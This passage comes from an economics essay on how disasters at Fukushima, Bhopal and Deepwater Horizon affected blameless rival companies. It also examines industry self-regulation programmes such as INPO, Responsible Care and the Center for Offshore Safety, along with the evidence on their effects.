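The American losses were not statistically significant. The French and German losses in the first week were only weakly significant, and because they cover just three companies, other news could easily distort them. The German government announced within days that it would rethink its nuclear policy, and shares in German solar companies rose by more than 50%. Investors there seem to have expected politicians, rather than customers, to turn against nuclear power.

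The average for Japan is also misleading. Company figures in a 2011 presentation by Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer show that Tohoku Electric's daily abnormal returns added up to a loss of about 15% in the first week, but much of this may have had nothing to do with nuclear power, because the earthquake had struck the region it served. The other seven blameless operators lost only 1.3% on average. Their larger losses came later, as the government considered who should pay and what to do with the remaining reactors, though the loss for all eight operators together over those four weeks was not significant.

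On 13 April, investors learned that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and ask other utilities to cover part of the compensation. TEPCO's shares had an abnormal gain of 11.4% that day. Shares in the other eight utilities all fell, by 3% on average, as much as they had lost in the whole first week. Japan later required every nuclear operator to contribute to a compensation fund. Sharing the bill protects victims if the company at fault cannot pay, but operators who learn only after an accident that they must contribute can no longer prevent that accident.

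The earthquake alone does not explain how much the blameless utilities lost. Kawashima and Takeda (2012), in *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices*, found that share prices fell more sharply at Japanese utilities with nuclear plants than at those without. Openness may have helped some companies. *Measuring CSR Disclosure when Assessing Stock Market Effects* found that, among nuclear utilities in several countries, those that had disclosed more about their environmental performance had smaller losses, but that merely publishing a report on social responsibility made no difference.

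The national shutdown cost other operators the most. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. As each one stopped for routine maintenance, local and national officials would not let it restart, and by May 2012 none was running. Two then operated for about a year, but Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015. Kansai Electric and Kyushu Electric, which had depended heavily on their reactors, made large losses.

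Japan's government estimated that replacing nuclear power cost about ¥3.6 trillion in extra fuel in the year to March 2014. In 2016 it put the cost of the accident itself, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant, at ¥21.5 trillion. Six years of shutdown at the 2013 rate would have cost as much as the accident, but fuel was unusually expensive that year, so later years cost less. Customers paid much of the extra fuel cost through higher bills.

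Tohoku Electric's planning protected its Onagawa plant from the 2011 tsunami, but it did not spare the company the consequences of TEPCO's disaster at Fukushima. Onagawa stayed shut for more than 13 years. Its No. 2 reactor restarted in October 2024, after the company had built a sea wall that rises 29 metres above sea level.

### Why knowing about a shared fate was not enough

Nuclear operators knew before 2011 that an accident anywhere could hurt them all. They had founded WANO for that reason, and they had watched two earlier disasters damage the whole industry.

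Before Fukushima, WANO's reviews concentrated on how well people operated a plant and did not examine whether its design could withstand a large tsunami. A plant could follow every procedure and still have its generators where they would flood. WANO has since added emergency planning and some aspects of design to its reviews. WANO was also less able than INPO to discipline its members, because no worldwide insurer tied their premiums to their grades.

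Limited liability may have weakened TEPCO's incentive to invest in safety. TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion just before the tsunami, less than a sixth of what the accident cost. Japanese law made the company liable without limit, but shareholders could lose no more than their shares were worth, and the government rescued TEPCO with public money.

Yet even these limited losses could have justified better defences. Suppose TEPCO's managers had put the yearly risk of such a tsunami at 0.1%. Ignoring interest, the expected loss to shareholders over 20 years would have been

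20 × 0.1% × ¥3.4 trillion = ¥68 billion

TEPCO's staff thought a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen, and watertight doors would have been much cheaper. The managers must have thought the risk was too low to justify the expense, expected someone else to bear part of the loss, or put off a decision they disliked.

Concern for the industry's reputation may even have made matters worse. A shared reputation gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason not to admit that one is possible. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that TEPCO and its regulators had worked together to avoid stricter rules, and that the company worried safety improvements could lead to lawsuits and shutdowns. If TEPCO had announced that a plant it called safe needed a much higher seawall, people near other coastal plants would have asked whether theirs did too.

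The American regulator, the NRC, could act without the industry's agreement. In 2012 it ordered all US plants to prepare for a long loss of power. Operators bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where a flood or earthquake should not destroy them all. The utilities paid for this although the Fukushima accident had happened in another country and had barely affected their share prices.

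### Changes to the NRC since 2025

The US government has changed the NRC, the regulator whose authority backs INPO. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also ordered it to reduce what he called unnecessary burdens in its oversight of operating reactors, and to reconsider its radiation limits. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, before Hanson's term ended.

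A separate order told the Department of Energy to approve some experimental reactors itself, aiming to have three running by July 2026. Developers can start operating these reactors before they have an NRC licence. Many of the developers are young companies with much less to lose in an accident than an established utility, but the public would probably blame the whole industry if one of their reactors failed.

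These orders do not change INPO's inspections or NEIL's premiums, and faster licensing does not necessarily make existing plants less safe. Some of the old rules may have cost a great deal and prevented very little harm. But Peach Bottom's managers changed course only after the NRC had shut their plant. If operators come to doubt that the NRC would shut a plant again, INPO will find it harder to get a company to improve when that company is willing to accept a bad grade and a higher premium.

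## The chemical industry after Bhopal

American chemical companies also responded to a disaster by setting up a joint safety programme, Responsible Care. Unlike INPO in the nuclear industry, it began without outside inspections. Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers can compare members with non-members, which is impossible for American nuclear plants.

### The leak and the settlement

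Shortly after midnight on 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and spread through the crowded neighbourhoods nearby. The plant belonged to an Indian company just over half owned by Union Carbide, an American chemical manufacturer. Water had entered a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. Several systems that should have contained the gas were out of service or could not cope with so much of it. Union Carbide blamed sabotage. The alternative explanation, according to *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995), is poor maintenance and a mistake by a badly trained employee.

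Estimates of the death toll vary widely, partly because many of the injured died later. Kalra and colleagues give at least 2,000 deaths, Barnett and King give 3,000 to 10,000, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give 20,000 in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Blacconiere and Patten (1994) give about 4,000 deaths and 200,000 injuries in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*.

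India sued Union Carbide for more than $3 billion but settled for $470 million in 1989. In 2023 India's Supreme Court rejected the government's request for more compensation. The settlement came to about $2,300 per victim, based on Blacconiere and Patten's count of the dead and injured. If Union Carbide had expected to pay so little, liability gave it only a weak reason to protect the plant's neighbours, and most of them were not customers it could lose.

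### Investors' first reaction

Kalra and colleagues divided American chemical companies other than Union Carbide into those that used similar chemicals and those that did not. Over the first five trading days, Union Carbide's shares had an abnormal loss of about 26%. Companies that used similar chemicals lost 1.9% and the others lost 1.2%, though both results were significant only at the 10% level. Within a month both groups had made up their losses, but Union Carbide had not.

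Blacconiere and Patten also found that other chemical companies lost value, but that the losses were smaller at companies that had said more about environmental matters in their financial reports before the leak. Blacconiere and Patten think investors expected stricter regulation after Bhopal and took these disclosures as a sign that a company was already managing the costs it might face. Companies could not have tailored these reports to the leak, but those that disclosed more may also have differed in other ways, for example by running less dangerous plants.

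Some companies can therefore partly separate their reputation from their industry's, at least among investors. But a detailed report does not prove that a plant is safe, and investors may reward a company for preparing for regulation even if people living near its plants are in as much danger as before.

### Smaller accidents began to hurt rivals more

The quick recovery in share prices suggests that investors soon stopped expecting Bhopal itself to cost other companies much. But the disaster seems to have changed how investors reacted to later accidents. A communications director at the chemical company Monsanto complained that "every chemical incident becomes a national story now."

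Barnett and King tested this with accidents reported in newspapers between 1980 and 2000. They found 359 possible cases and kept 92, all accidents at chemical plants or refineries that injured or killed somebody. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They then measured the abnormal returns of other companies with chemical operations over the five days after each accident. Their sample included 735 companies.

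An average accident, which injured three or four employees, reduced the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%. If an employee died, the company lost another 2.6%. The effect on other companies in the same line of business changed over time:

| Period | Rivals' loss after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | about 1.1% |
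| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | negligible |

Suppose an industry has ten companies of equal value, and one has an accident and loses 1.4% of its value. That company bears 34% of the industry's total loss if each rival loses 0.3%, but only 12% if each rival loses 1.1%. The comparison is rough because the 1.4% is an average for the whole period, but it shows how Bhopal could have made free-riding worse, since a careless company now did more damage to its rivals for every dollar it lost itself.

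These figures are based on few accidents. Only 4% of Barnett and King's observations come from before Bhopal and about 17% from the five years after it, which suggests roughly four accidents in the first period and sixteen in the second. Each accident provides hundreds of observations, but they are not independent because chemical companies' shares often rise and fall together. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its exact size.

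### A programme without inspectors

The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole.

The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. A similar programme had begun in Canada in 1985. Members had to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered communication with neighbours, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, employees' health and safety, transport, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers.

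The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required members to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or simply by using less paper in its offices.

Each member company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time of King and Lenox's study. It relied instead on what one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," holding meetings where executives could press laggards to improve.

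The association later became stricter. Barnett and King report that new leaders disciplined some members for lax behaviour. In 2002 the association said it had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to The Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

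Even then, chemical associations in many countries did not require their members to take part in the programme, according to *Voluntary Codes*, a study of private standards. A strict American programme would do little to prevent another Bhopal at a company that belonged only to a laxer association abroad.

### Who joined, and who benefited?

About 130 of the roughly 1,500 American chemical companies in King and Lenox's sample took part in 1990. They were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the plants. Well-known companies and those that made mainly chemicals were also more likely to join. This fits the theory, because a company with a large stake in the industry's reputation may find it worthwhile to protect that reputation even if others free-ride.

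But companies that polluted more than others of the same size and sector were also more likely to join. They may have wanted help to improve, or hoped membership would make them look more responsible than they were.

Barnett and King found that the programme helped companies whether or not they were members. Before it began, other companies lost about 0.8 percentage points more after an accident at an association member than after one at a non-member. The programme reduced the loss from members' accidents by about 1.1 points, which more than removed the difference. But members lost as much as non-members when another company had an accident, so they were paying for a benefit that non-members received free.

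Barnett and King suggest that large companies may have pressed their suppliers to take part, since chemical companies buy much of what they need from one another. That pressure may have kept free-riding from undermining the programme, but the evidence for it is anecdotal.

In *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush*, Michael Barnett (2007) found that chemical companies' share prices became more volatile after Bhopal. After Responsible Care began, volatility fell for its members but not for non-members. Membership may therefore have made a company's shares less risky, even though it did not reduce the average loss from a rival's accident.

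Barnett and King think investors reacted less to members' accidents because of better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he had lost his earlier fears and was impressed by how open the company had been. If people already understand the risks at a plant, an accident there tells them less about the dangers elsewhere.

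But Barnett and King did not measure how much each company communicated, so they could not test this explanation. They did test whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found no significant effect of time passing. In 1986 Congress also required companies to report their toxic emissions and to share information about hazardous chemicals with local emergency planners, and in 1992 the government adopted a safety standard for dangerous chemical processes. These rules applied to both members and non-members, so they do not easily explain why the improvement was concentrated in accidents at member companies.

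### Did members pollute less?

A smaller reaction from investors does not mean that plants had become safer or cleaner. King and Lenox studied pollution from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with what would be expected for its size and type of business.

Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Their results provide no evidence that the programme reduced pollution and only weak evidence that it did harm.

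Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies chose whether to join. If companies that found pollution hard to reduce were more likely to join, members would look worse than non-members even if the programme had helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by finding reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but should not directly affect pollution from the same company's plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant became cleaner after its owner joined for this reason, the improvement could be attributed to the programme.

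This working paper found no average reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants increased their toxic air pollution per employee by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered more plants and estimated an average increase of 15.9%.

The method has its own weakness, because the programme would appear to have increased pollution in Louisiana if a company under pressure in New Jersey had moved its dirtiest production there. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither research team found the promised reduction.

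### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. But members may have run more dangerous plants, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again looked for a reason to join that was unrelated to how dangerous a plant was. Federal rules required some companies to cut certain air pollutants. Those companies already had to do some of the work required by Responsible Care, so joining cost them less. Equipment that removes pollutants from exhaust gases should have little direct effect on whether a worker falls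 or a tank explodes.

With this method, they estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. They also estimated its effect on a smaller group of accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of safety rules related to the codes. The full results, from their presentation of the study, are as follows:

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All accidents | Accidents related to process safety or the codes |
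|---|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Members, estimated with the programme | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Members, estimated without the programme | 4.31 | 6.70 |

The last row cannot be right, because the second group is part of the first and so cannot contain more accidents. The estimates also imply that, without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members had. Both reductions were significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

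Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. By this method, the programme prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 29% if members would otherwise have had 2.25 accidents per 100 plants instead of 1.59. This estimate is easier to believe, but it depends on having measured everything that made some plants more dangerous than others. For example, careful managers might be more likely both to join the programme and to prevent accidents, and the data do not measure how careful managers were.

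A programme can reduce accidents without reducing pollution. Preventing accidents saves a company money, whereas reducing pollution that the law allows often doesn't. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the property damage from an accident at about $26 million, so preventing 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year would save an average of about $170,000 per plant. Closer attention from managers can also improve safety, and workers have an obvious interest in cooperating, while reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment.

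Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents from mandatory certification by outside auditors, which began in 2005. They compared members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. A modest improvement would be hard to detect because accidents are rare. Members may also have improved before 2005 because they knew that auditors were coming.

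These studies provide little evidence about the risk of another Bhopal, because most of the accidents they counted hurt only a few employees. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had wrongly treated its falling rate of personal injuries as evidence that it was controlling the risk of major explosions. A programme that prevents falls and burns may do little to prevent a toxic release that kills thousands of people living nearby.

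### When repairing a reputation weakens the case for safety

Responsible Care seems to have done more to reduce the harm that accidents did to rivals than to reduce accidents. The earlier example of five firms shows why this matters. An accident costs the firm responsible $1 billion in damages and each of the five firms $2 billion in lost reputation. No firm would pay for a $60 million precaution alone, but all five would gain from agreeing to pay for it together.

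Now suppose a public relations campaign persuades people to blame only the firm that had the accident, so its rivals lose nothing. Each firm still saves $30 million a year by taking precautions, but it no longer benefits from precautions at the other four, so the firms have no reason to make the agreement. By the industry benchmark, they no longer under-invest, although their plants are as dangerous to outsiders as before.

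Barnett and King found something close to this. Responsible Care reduced the damage that members' accidents did to other companies, which also gave those companies less reason to press careless members to improve. If the campaign also reduced the loss to the firm that had the accident, from $2 billion to $1 billion, precautions would save that firm only $20 million a year, and it would stop paying for any that cost between $20 million and $30 million.

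King and Lenox describe a related danger. If membership makes all companies look alike, a careless one can point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice. It may then have less to fear from an accident than before it joined.

Better communication can be honest, however. If people had overestimated the danger from most plants after Bhopal, accurate information would rightly have calmed them. Plant tours can also help neighbours ask better questions and press for improvements. But outsiders need a way to check a company's account, and for more than a decade Responsible Care did not require independent checks.

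### Federal accident rules since 2024

In March 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) strengthened its accident-prevention rules for plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. After a serious accident, a plant would have to hire an outside auditor and investigate the underlying causes. Some refineries and chemical plants would also have to study safer chemicals and processes. The American Chemistry Council, which runs Responsible Care, criticised the new requirements.

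In March 2025, under President Trump, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 requirements. Most of them were not due to take effect until May 2027, so accident rates in 2025 and 2026 cannot show whether they would have worked. The White House also proposed abolishing the Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and publishes its findings.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran favour using industry programmes to supplement regulation. Every plant they studied was subject to federal inspections and fines, so even if Responsible Care prevented as many accidents as they estimate, their results do not show that it would do so without a regulator.

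## Offshore oil and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, blameless oil companies lost money mainly because the US government stopped them drilling. Consumers mostly blamed BP. The disaster also showed that neither BP nor its rivals had equipment ready to cap a well leaking a mile below the surface.

### Was it one company's failure?

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing an exploratory well, Macondo, 49 miles off the coast of Louisiana. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well. Oil and gas surged up to the rig and exploded. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped before BP stopped the flow 87 days later.

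In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama had appointed, listed nine decisions that had increased the risk. The companies had a safer alternative in every case, and seven of the nine decisions saved time. For example, BP skipped a check on the cement, and the crew carried on after a pressure test gave troubling results that nobody could explain.

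The commission concluded that "the root causes are systemic", Scientific American's *Safety First* reports. William Reilly, one of its chairmen, gave as a reason that Transocean and Halliburton worked for oil companies in virtually every ocean, according to International Business Times' *Management failure key to Deepwater blowout, report says*. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, complained that the commission was casting doubt on every company after studying only one accident, National Geographic reported.

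API's argument had some merit. Other companies hired the same contractors, but BP made at least seven of the nine decisions, and its Texas City refinery had exploded five years earlier. Executives from rival companies told Congress that they would have designed the well differently.

But the commission had evidence about the rest of the industry too. Companies reported 79 losses of well control in the US part of the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies failed to report many injuries. The industry had also opposed a rule requiring every operator to have a documented safety management system, and the regulator did not adopt such a rule until September 2010.

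### Five companies with nearly the same plan

The strongest evidence of a shared failure comes from the companies' spill response plans. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, lawmakers compared BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. The plans were nearly identical, and the same contractor had written much of them. Several discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there, and some gave contact details for an expert who had died years earlier.

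The commission found that the clean-up capacity promised in the industry's plans did not exist. The only method BP's exploration plan named for stopping a leak if the seabed valves failed was to drill a second well to intercept the first, which would take months. Companies had spent billions of dollars on technology for drilling in deep water and, in the commission's words, "essentially nothing" on dealing with a disaster there.

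BP had to invent equipment while the oil was flowing. The valves on the Macondo well had a single pressure gauge, accurate only to within 400 pounds per square inch, and nothing to show how far they had closed, so engineers used gamma rays to find out. Low estimates of how much oil was escaping also seem to have hampered early attempts to stop it.

### Why nobody bought the equipment

Equipment for capping a deepwater well is expensive and almost always idle, but one set can protect many wells. Suppose it costs $1 billion, lasts 20 years and would cut the cost of a blowout to the company responsible by $40 billion. If a company has a 0.1% yearly chance of a blowout, buying the equipment for itself would save it

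20 × 0.1% × $40 billion = $800 million

so it would not pay $1 billion. Ten such companies would save $8 billion between them, and each would need to contribute only $100 million. A company that was willing to buy the equipment alone might still wait, hoping that a rival would buy it first and rent it out in an emergency.

Sharing the equipment would be worthwhile even if nobody blamed one oil company for another's accident. A shared reputation makes it more valuable, because each company also benefits when a rival's leak ends sooner.

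But the cost to a single company cannot explain why companies did not buy the equipment together. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, oil companies had set up a jointly funded organisation to clean up oil on the surface, and they could have added equipment for capping wells on the seabed if they had thought they would need it. The commission blamed complacency, and its evidence fits the view that companies misjudged the risk at least as well as it fits free-riding.

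The government had not pressed them either. Congress never provided even half the spill research money it had authorised in 1990, and the regulator's budget stayed flat or fell while deepwater production boomed.

In July 2010, three months after the blowout, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would spend $1 billion on a joint containment system. They formed the Marine Well Containment Company to run it, and BP joined later. Smaller operators made a similar arrangement with Helix Energy Solutions, whose ships had helped at Macondo.

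The speed of this response suggests that the accident changed the companies' view of the risk. But they also needed to persuade the government to let them drill again, and the government soon required operators to show they had access to containment equipment. We therefore cannot tell how much the companies would have spent without that pressure.

Shared equipment is useful only if somebody keeps it ready. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, the local response company, jointly owned by several oil companies, had its barge out of service for repairs. The barge reached the tanker many hours later than the company had promised in its plan. In 2012 the US regulator tested the new system in the Gulf by having Shell lower a cap onto a mock well nearly 7,000 feet down.

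### The drilling ban

In late May 2010 the government suspended deepwater exploratory drilling, which stopped work on 33 rigs. A court blocked the order in June, but the government issued a new one in July and lifted it on 12 October. It did not approve a new deepwater well of the kind the ban had covered until February 2011.

The commission wrote that the disaster caused "economic havoc" for companies that had nothing to do with Macondo. BP's $20 billion victims' fund did not pay claims for losses from the drilling ban. BP separately gave $100 million to help unemployed rig workers, but other companies bore most of their own losses.

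The ban treated careful and careless companies alike, but it was partly justified. BP's rivals had much the same spill plan, so they could not have stopped a similar leak quickly. The Macondo clean-up was also using most of the available ships and equipment, leaving little for a second spill.

Companies' losses depended on how much of their business was drilling in the Gulf, because the ban stopped new wells but not production from existing ones. If a rig that earned its owner $400,000 a day stood idle from late May to mid-October, the owner would lose about $55 million. That could be a disaster for a small contractor whose only two rigs were in the Gulf, but it would barely affect a company like ExxonMobil, which made about $30 billion in profit that year. A contractor with rigs in Brazil or West Africa would lose nothing on those rigs, and some owners moved idle rigs abroad.

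### BP's reputation and everyone else's

McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022), in *Penalties for industrial accidents*, studied BP's reputation with consumers from 2007 to 2017, using YouGov surveys that score brands from −100 to +100. To estimate how BP would have scored without the blowout, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other brands that had closely matched BP's score beforehand. Shell made up 76% of it, and the rest included Walmart and Craigslist.

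BP's score fell about 50 points below the control. It recovered almost half of this within 18 months but was still about 15 points lower at the end of 2017.

If the spill had also damaged Shell, this comparison would understate BP's loss. McGuire and colleagues therefore compared Shell and seven other petrol brands with controls that contained no oil companies. They found no sign that the blowout had harmed any of the eight brands, including Arco, which BP had owned since 2000. Consumers seem to have blamed only the brand they saw named in the news, rather than the whole industry or every brand BP owned.

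Consumers singled out BP even though petrol is much the same whoever sells it. They had little reason to think that other companies drilled more safely, but BP's name was on the news every night for months. This counts against the idea that consumers always judge companies with similar products together. But the government's opinion mattered too, and it stopped BP's rivals drilling anyway.

### What happened to share prices

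BP's share price roughly halved in the two months after the blowout, but McGuire and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on its returns over the next two years or the five after that. Holtmaat, McGuire and Prakash go further in a summary, *Stock Markets Fail to Punish Firms that Cause Harm* (2022), writing that investors imposed no discernible penalty on BP or its rivals.

One estimate is that BP lost about 1.1% a month for two years compared with what the market's movements would predict, or about 27% in total. BP had been worth about $170 billion in 2009, so this would be a loss of roughly $46 billion. The estimate is not statistically significant, because share prices vary so much over two years that even a loss of this size could be chance, but this does not show that BP had no lasting loss. *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna, 2010)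 also points to lasting losses, reporting that similar industrial accidents cost companies about 12% of their market value after six months.

McGuire and colleagues also built a control for each of nine other oil and gas companies. They measured how far each company's returns strayed from its control after the blowout, divided by how far they had strayed before it. A ratio well above 1 could indicate an effect, in either direction. These are some of the results:

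| Company | First two years | Next five years |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 1.65 | 6.79 |
| Shell | 0.87 | 7.84 |
| ExxonMobil | 0.99 | 7.24 |
| Chevron | 1.43 | 3.15 |
| Cabot Oil & Gas | 2.41 | 6.24 |

None of the estimated effects is statistically significant. But the test did not clearly detect even the blowout's effect on BP, so it would miss most spillovers. Cabot, which mainly produced gas from wells on land, has the highest ratio for the first two years. Its shares roughly doubled in 2011 as its Pennsylvania gas fields boomed, which had nothing to do with Macondo. In the later period, ExxonMobil and Shell diverged more from their controls than BP did, probably because oil prices collapsed in 2014.

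The study covered large oil producers but left out rig contractors, the companies most likely to have suffered from the ban. It also used monthly figures, so it could not isolate the days on which the government announced or lifted the ban. It gives little reason to think the blowout did lasting damage to the big oil companies, but it cannot show how much contractors lost.

### Why the Exxon Valdez spill is hard to compare

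Oil prices complicate the evidence from the *Exxon Valdez* spill even more. The tanker spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil into Prince William Sound in March 1989, and the port of Valdez closed for several days. Valdez shipped about a quarter of the crude oil produced in the United States, so prices rose. A rival selling oil from elsewhere could gain from the higher price but lose from the public's anger. If investors expected new rules to reduce the rival's value by 1% and higher prices to add 2%, its shares would rise by 1%, and a researcher using an event study could mistake that rise for the effect of customers switching from Exxon.

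The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, required new tankers to have double hulls. This made shipping oil more expensive for every company, including those that had never had a spill. As after Macondo, most of the harm to rivals came from government action. People kept buying petrol, and most of those hurt by the Exxon Valdez spill were fishermen and coastal residents.

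Spending on spill response fell as memories of the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska faded. In 2010 crews still relied on floating barriers, skimmers and chemical dispersants, the same methods as in 1989.

### An institute like the nuclear industry's

The commission proposed that oil companies set up a safety institute modelled partly on INPO, the body that inspects American nuclear plants. The institute would audit each company, compare the companies' records at meetings of chief executives, and share the results with insurers and business partners. The government might later make membership compulsory. The commission insisted that the institute be separate from API, because a trade association that lobbies for the industry could not credibly judge the industry's safety.

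It had reason to worry. API wrote many of the industry's technical standards, and the government based its own rules on them. In *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, Oil Change International, a campaign group opposed to fossil fuels, quotes the commission as finding that some of these standards represented the "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could easily meet, and that this had weakened federal regulation.

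The industry adopted only part of the proposal. In March 2011 API announced a Center for Offshore Safety, which it would run through its own standards division (McIntyre, 2011, *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*). The centre shares safety lessons among its members and accredits the auditors who check companies' safety management systems. McGuire and colleagues say they found little evidence of a voluntary industry programme to prevent accidents, but they seem to overlook the centre.

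In 2016 the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* repeated the call for an independent institute, in which every company operating in federal waters would take part. It credited the centre with important contributions but warned that the centre's link to API raised doubts about its objectivity.

Part of the explanation is that offshore drilling differs from nuclear power. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* points out that INPO inspected 66 fixed sites belonging to 26 utilities. There are more oil companies, their rigs move, and there may be several good ways to drill a well. The companies also compete, so they have trade secrets to protect, and cooperation between their executives could break antitrust law.

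An independent body would have faced the same antitrust rules and moving rigs, so these difficulties do not explain why API kept control of the centre. The incentives were also weaker than in the nuclear industry, where a company that INPO expelled would struggle to get insurance. A large oil company could insure itself. And once the government lifted the ban, companies had less need to convince anyone that they could police one another.

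BP's rivals could also protect their reputations by claiming to be safer than BP. Shell suggested that the accident would not have happened if Shell had been in charge. If consumers already blamed only BP, as the surveys suggest, such claims were cheaper than submitting to tough inspections.

### Limited liability as a rival explanation

Oil companies might have neglected safety because they did not expect to pay for a disaster. In 2010 the Oil Pollution Act capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, not counting clean-up costs. Operators only had to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million. The commission concluded that such low limits gave companies little incentive to improve safety.

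This explanation does not fit BP well. The cap did not apply if a company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule, so BP could not count on it. BP waived the cap and has since paid more than $60 billion in compensation, fines and clean-up costs. Two partners that together owned 35% of the well, but did not run it, paid BP about $5 billion to settle its claims against them.

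BP's own interests should have made it more careful. Drilling the well cost roughly $1 million a day. If a blowout would cost BP $60 billion, a safety check that took an extra day was worth the money as long as it reduced the chance of a blowout by more than 1 in 60,000. Managers could not have known the eventual bill, but even if they had expected a tenth of it, the threshold would have been only 1 in 6,000. BP's hurried decisions therefore seem more likely to reflect misjudged odds, or managers' reluctance to fall further behind schedule, than a calculated bet that others would pay.

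Limited liability matters much more for small companies, which can go bankrupt instead of paying for the damage they cause. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied the effects of a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas producers to buy bonds, which insure against environmental damage that the producers cannot pay for themselves. Insurers charged more to companies with few assets or poor safety records, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

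Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. This is direct evidence that small companies had been less careful because they could avoid paying for damage by going bankrupt. Shared reputation is an unlikely explanation, because the law changed who would pay for damage and did not make companies easier to tell apart. But Boomhower studied ordinary pollution from Texas wells, so his results do not show how much insurance would reduce the risk of a deepwater catastrophe.

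Companies can also sell their obligations to a buyer who cannot meet them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of sales of American wells between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to be sold to low-value companies, and wells that were sold were less likely to be plugged later. A bond that stayed with the well would reduce this problem, because the money would be available whoever owned the well.

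The commission suggested that small offshore companies could pool their risks through mutual insurance, with riskier companies paying higher premiums. Critics of higher liability limits argued that insurers would withdraw, forcing small companies out of the Gulf. The Texas results suggest that some small companies would leave, but that their departure could make the industry safer.

### Offshore rules since 2010

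The old regulator had both collected oil revenue and policed safety. In 2011 the government split it and created a separate safety agency. New rules in 2016 set stricter standards for controlling wells. The Trump administration loosened some of them in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some again in 2023.

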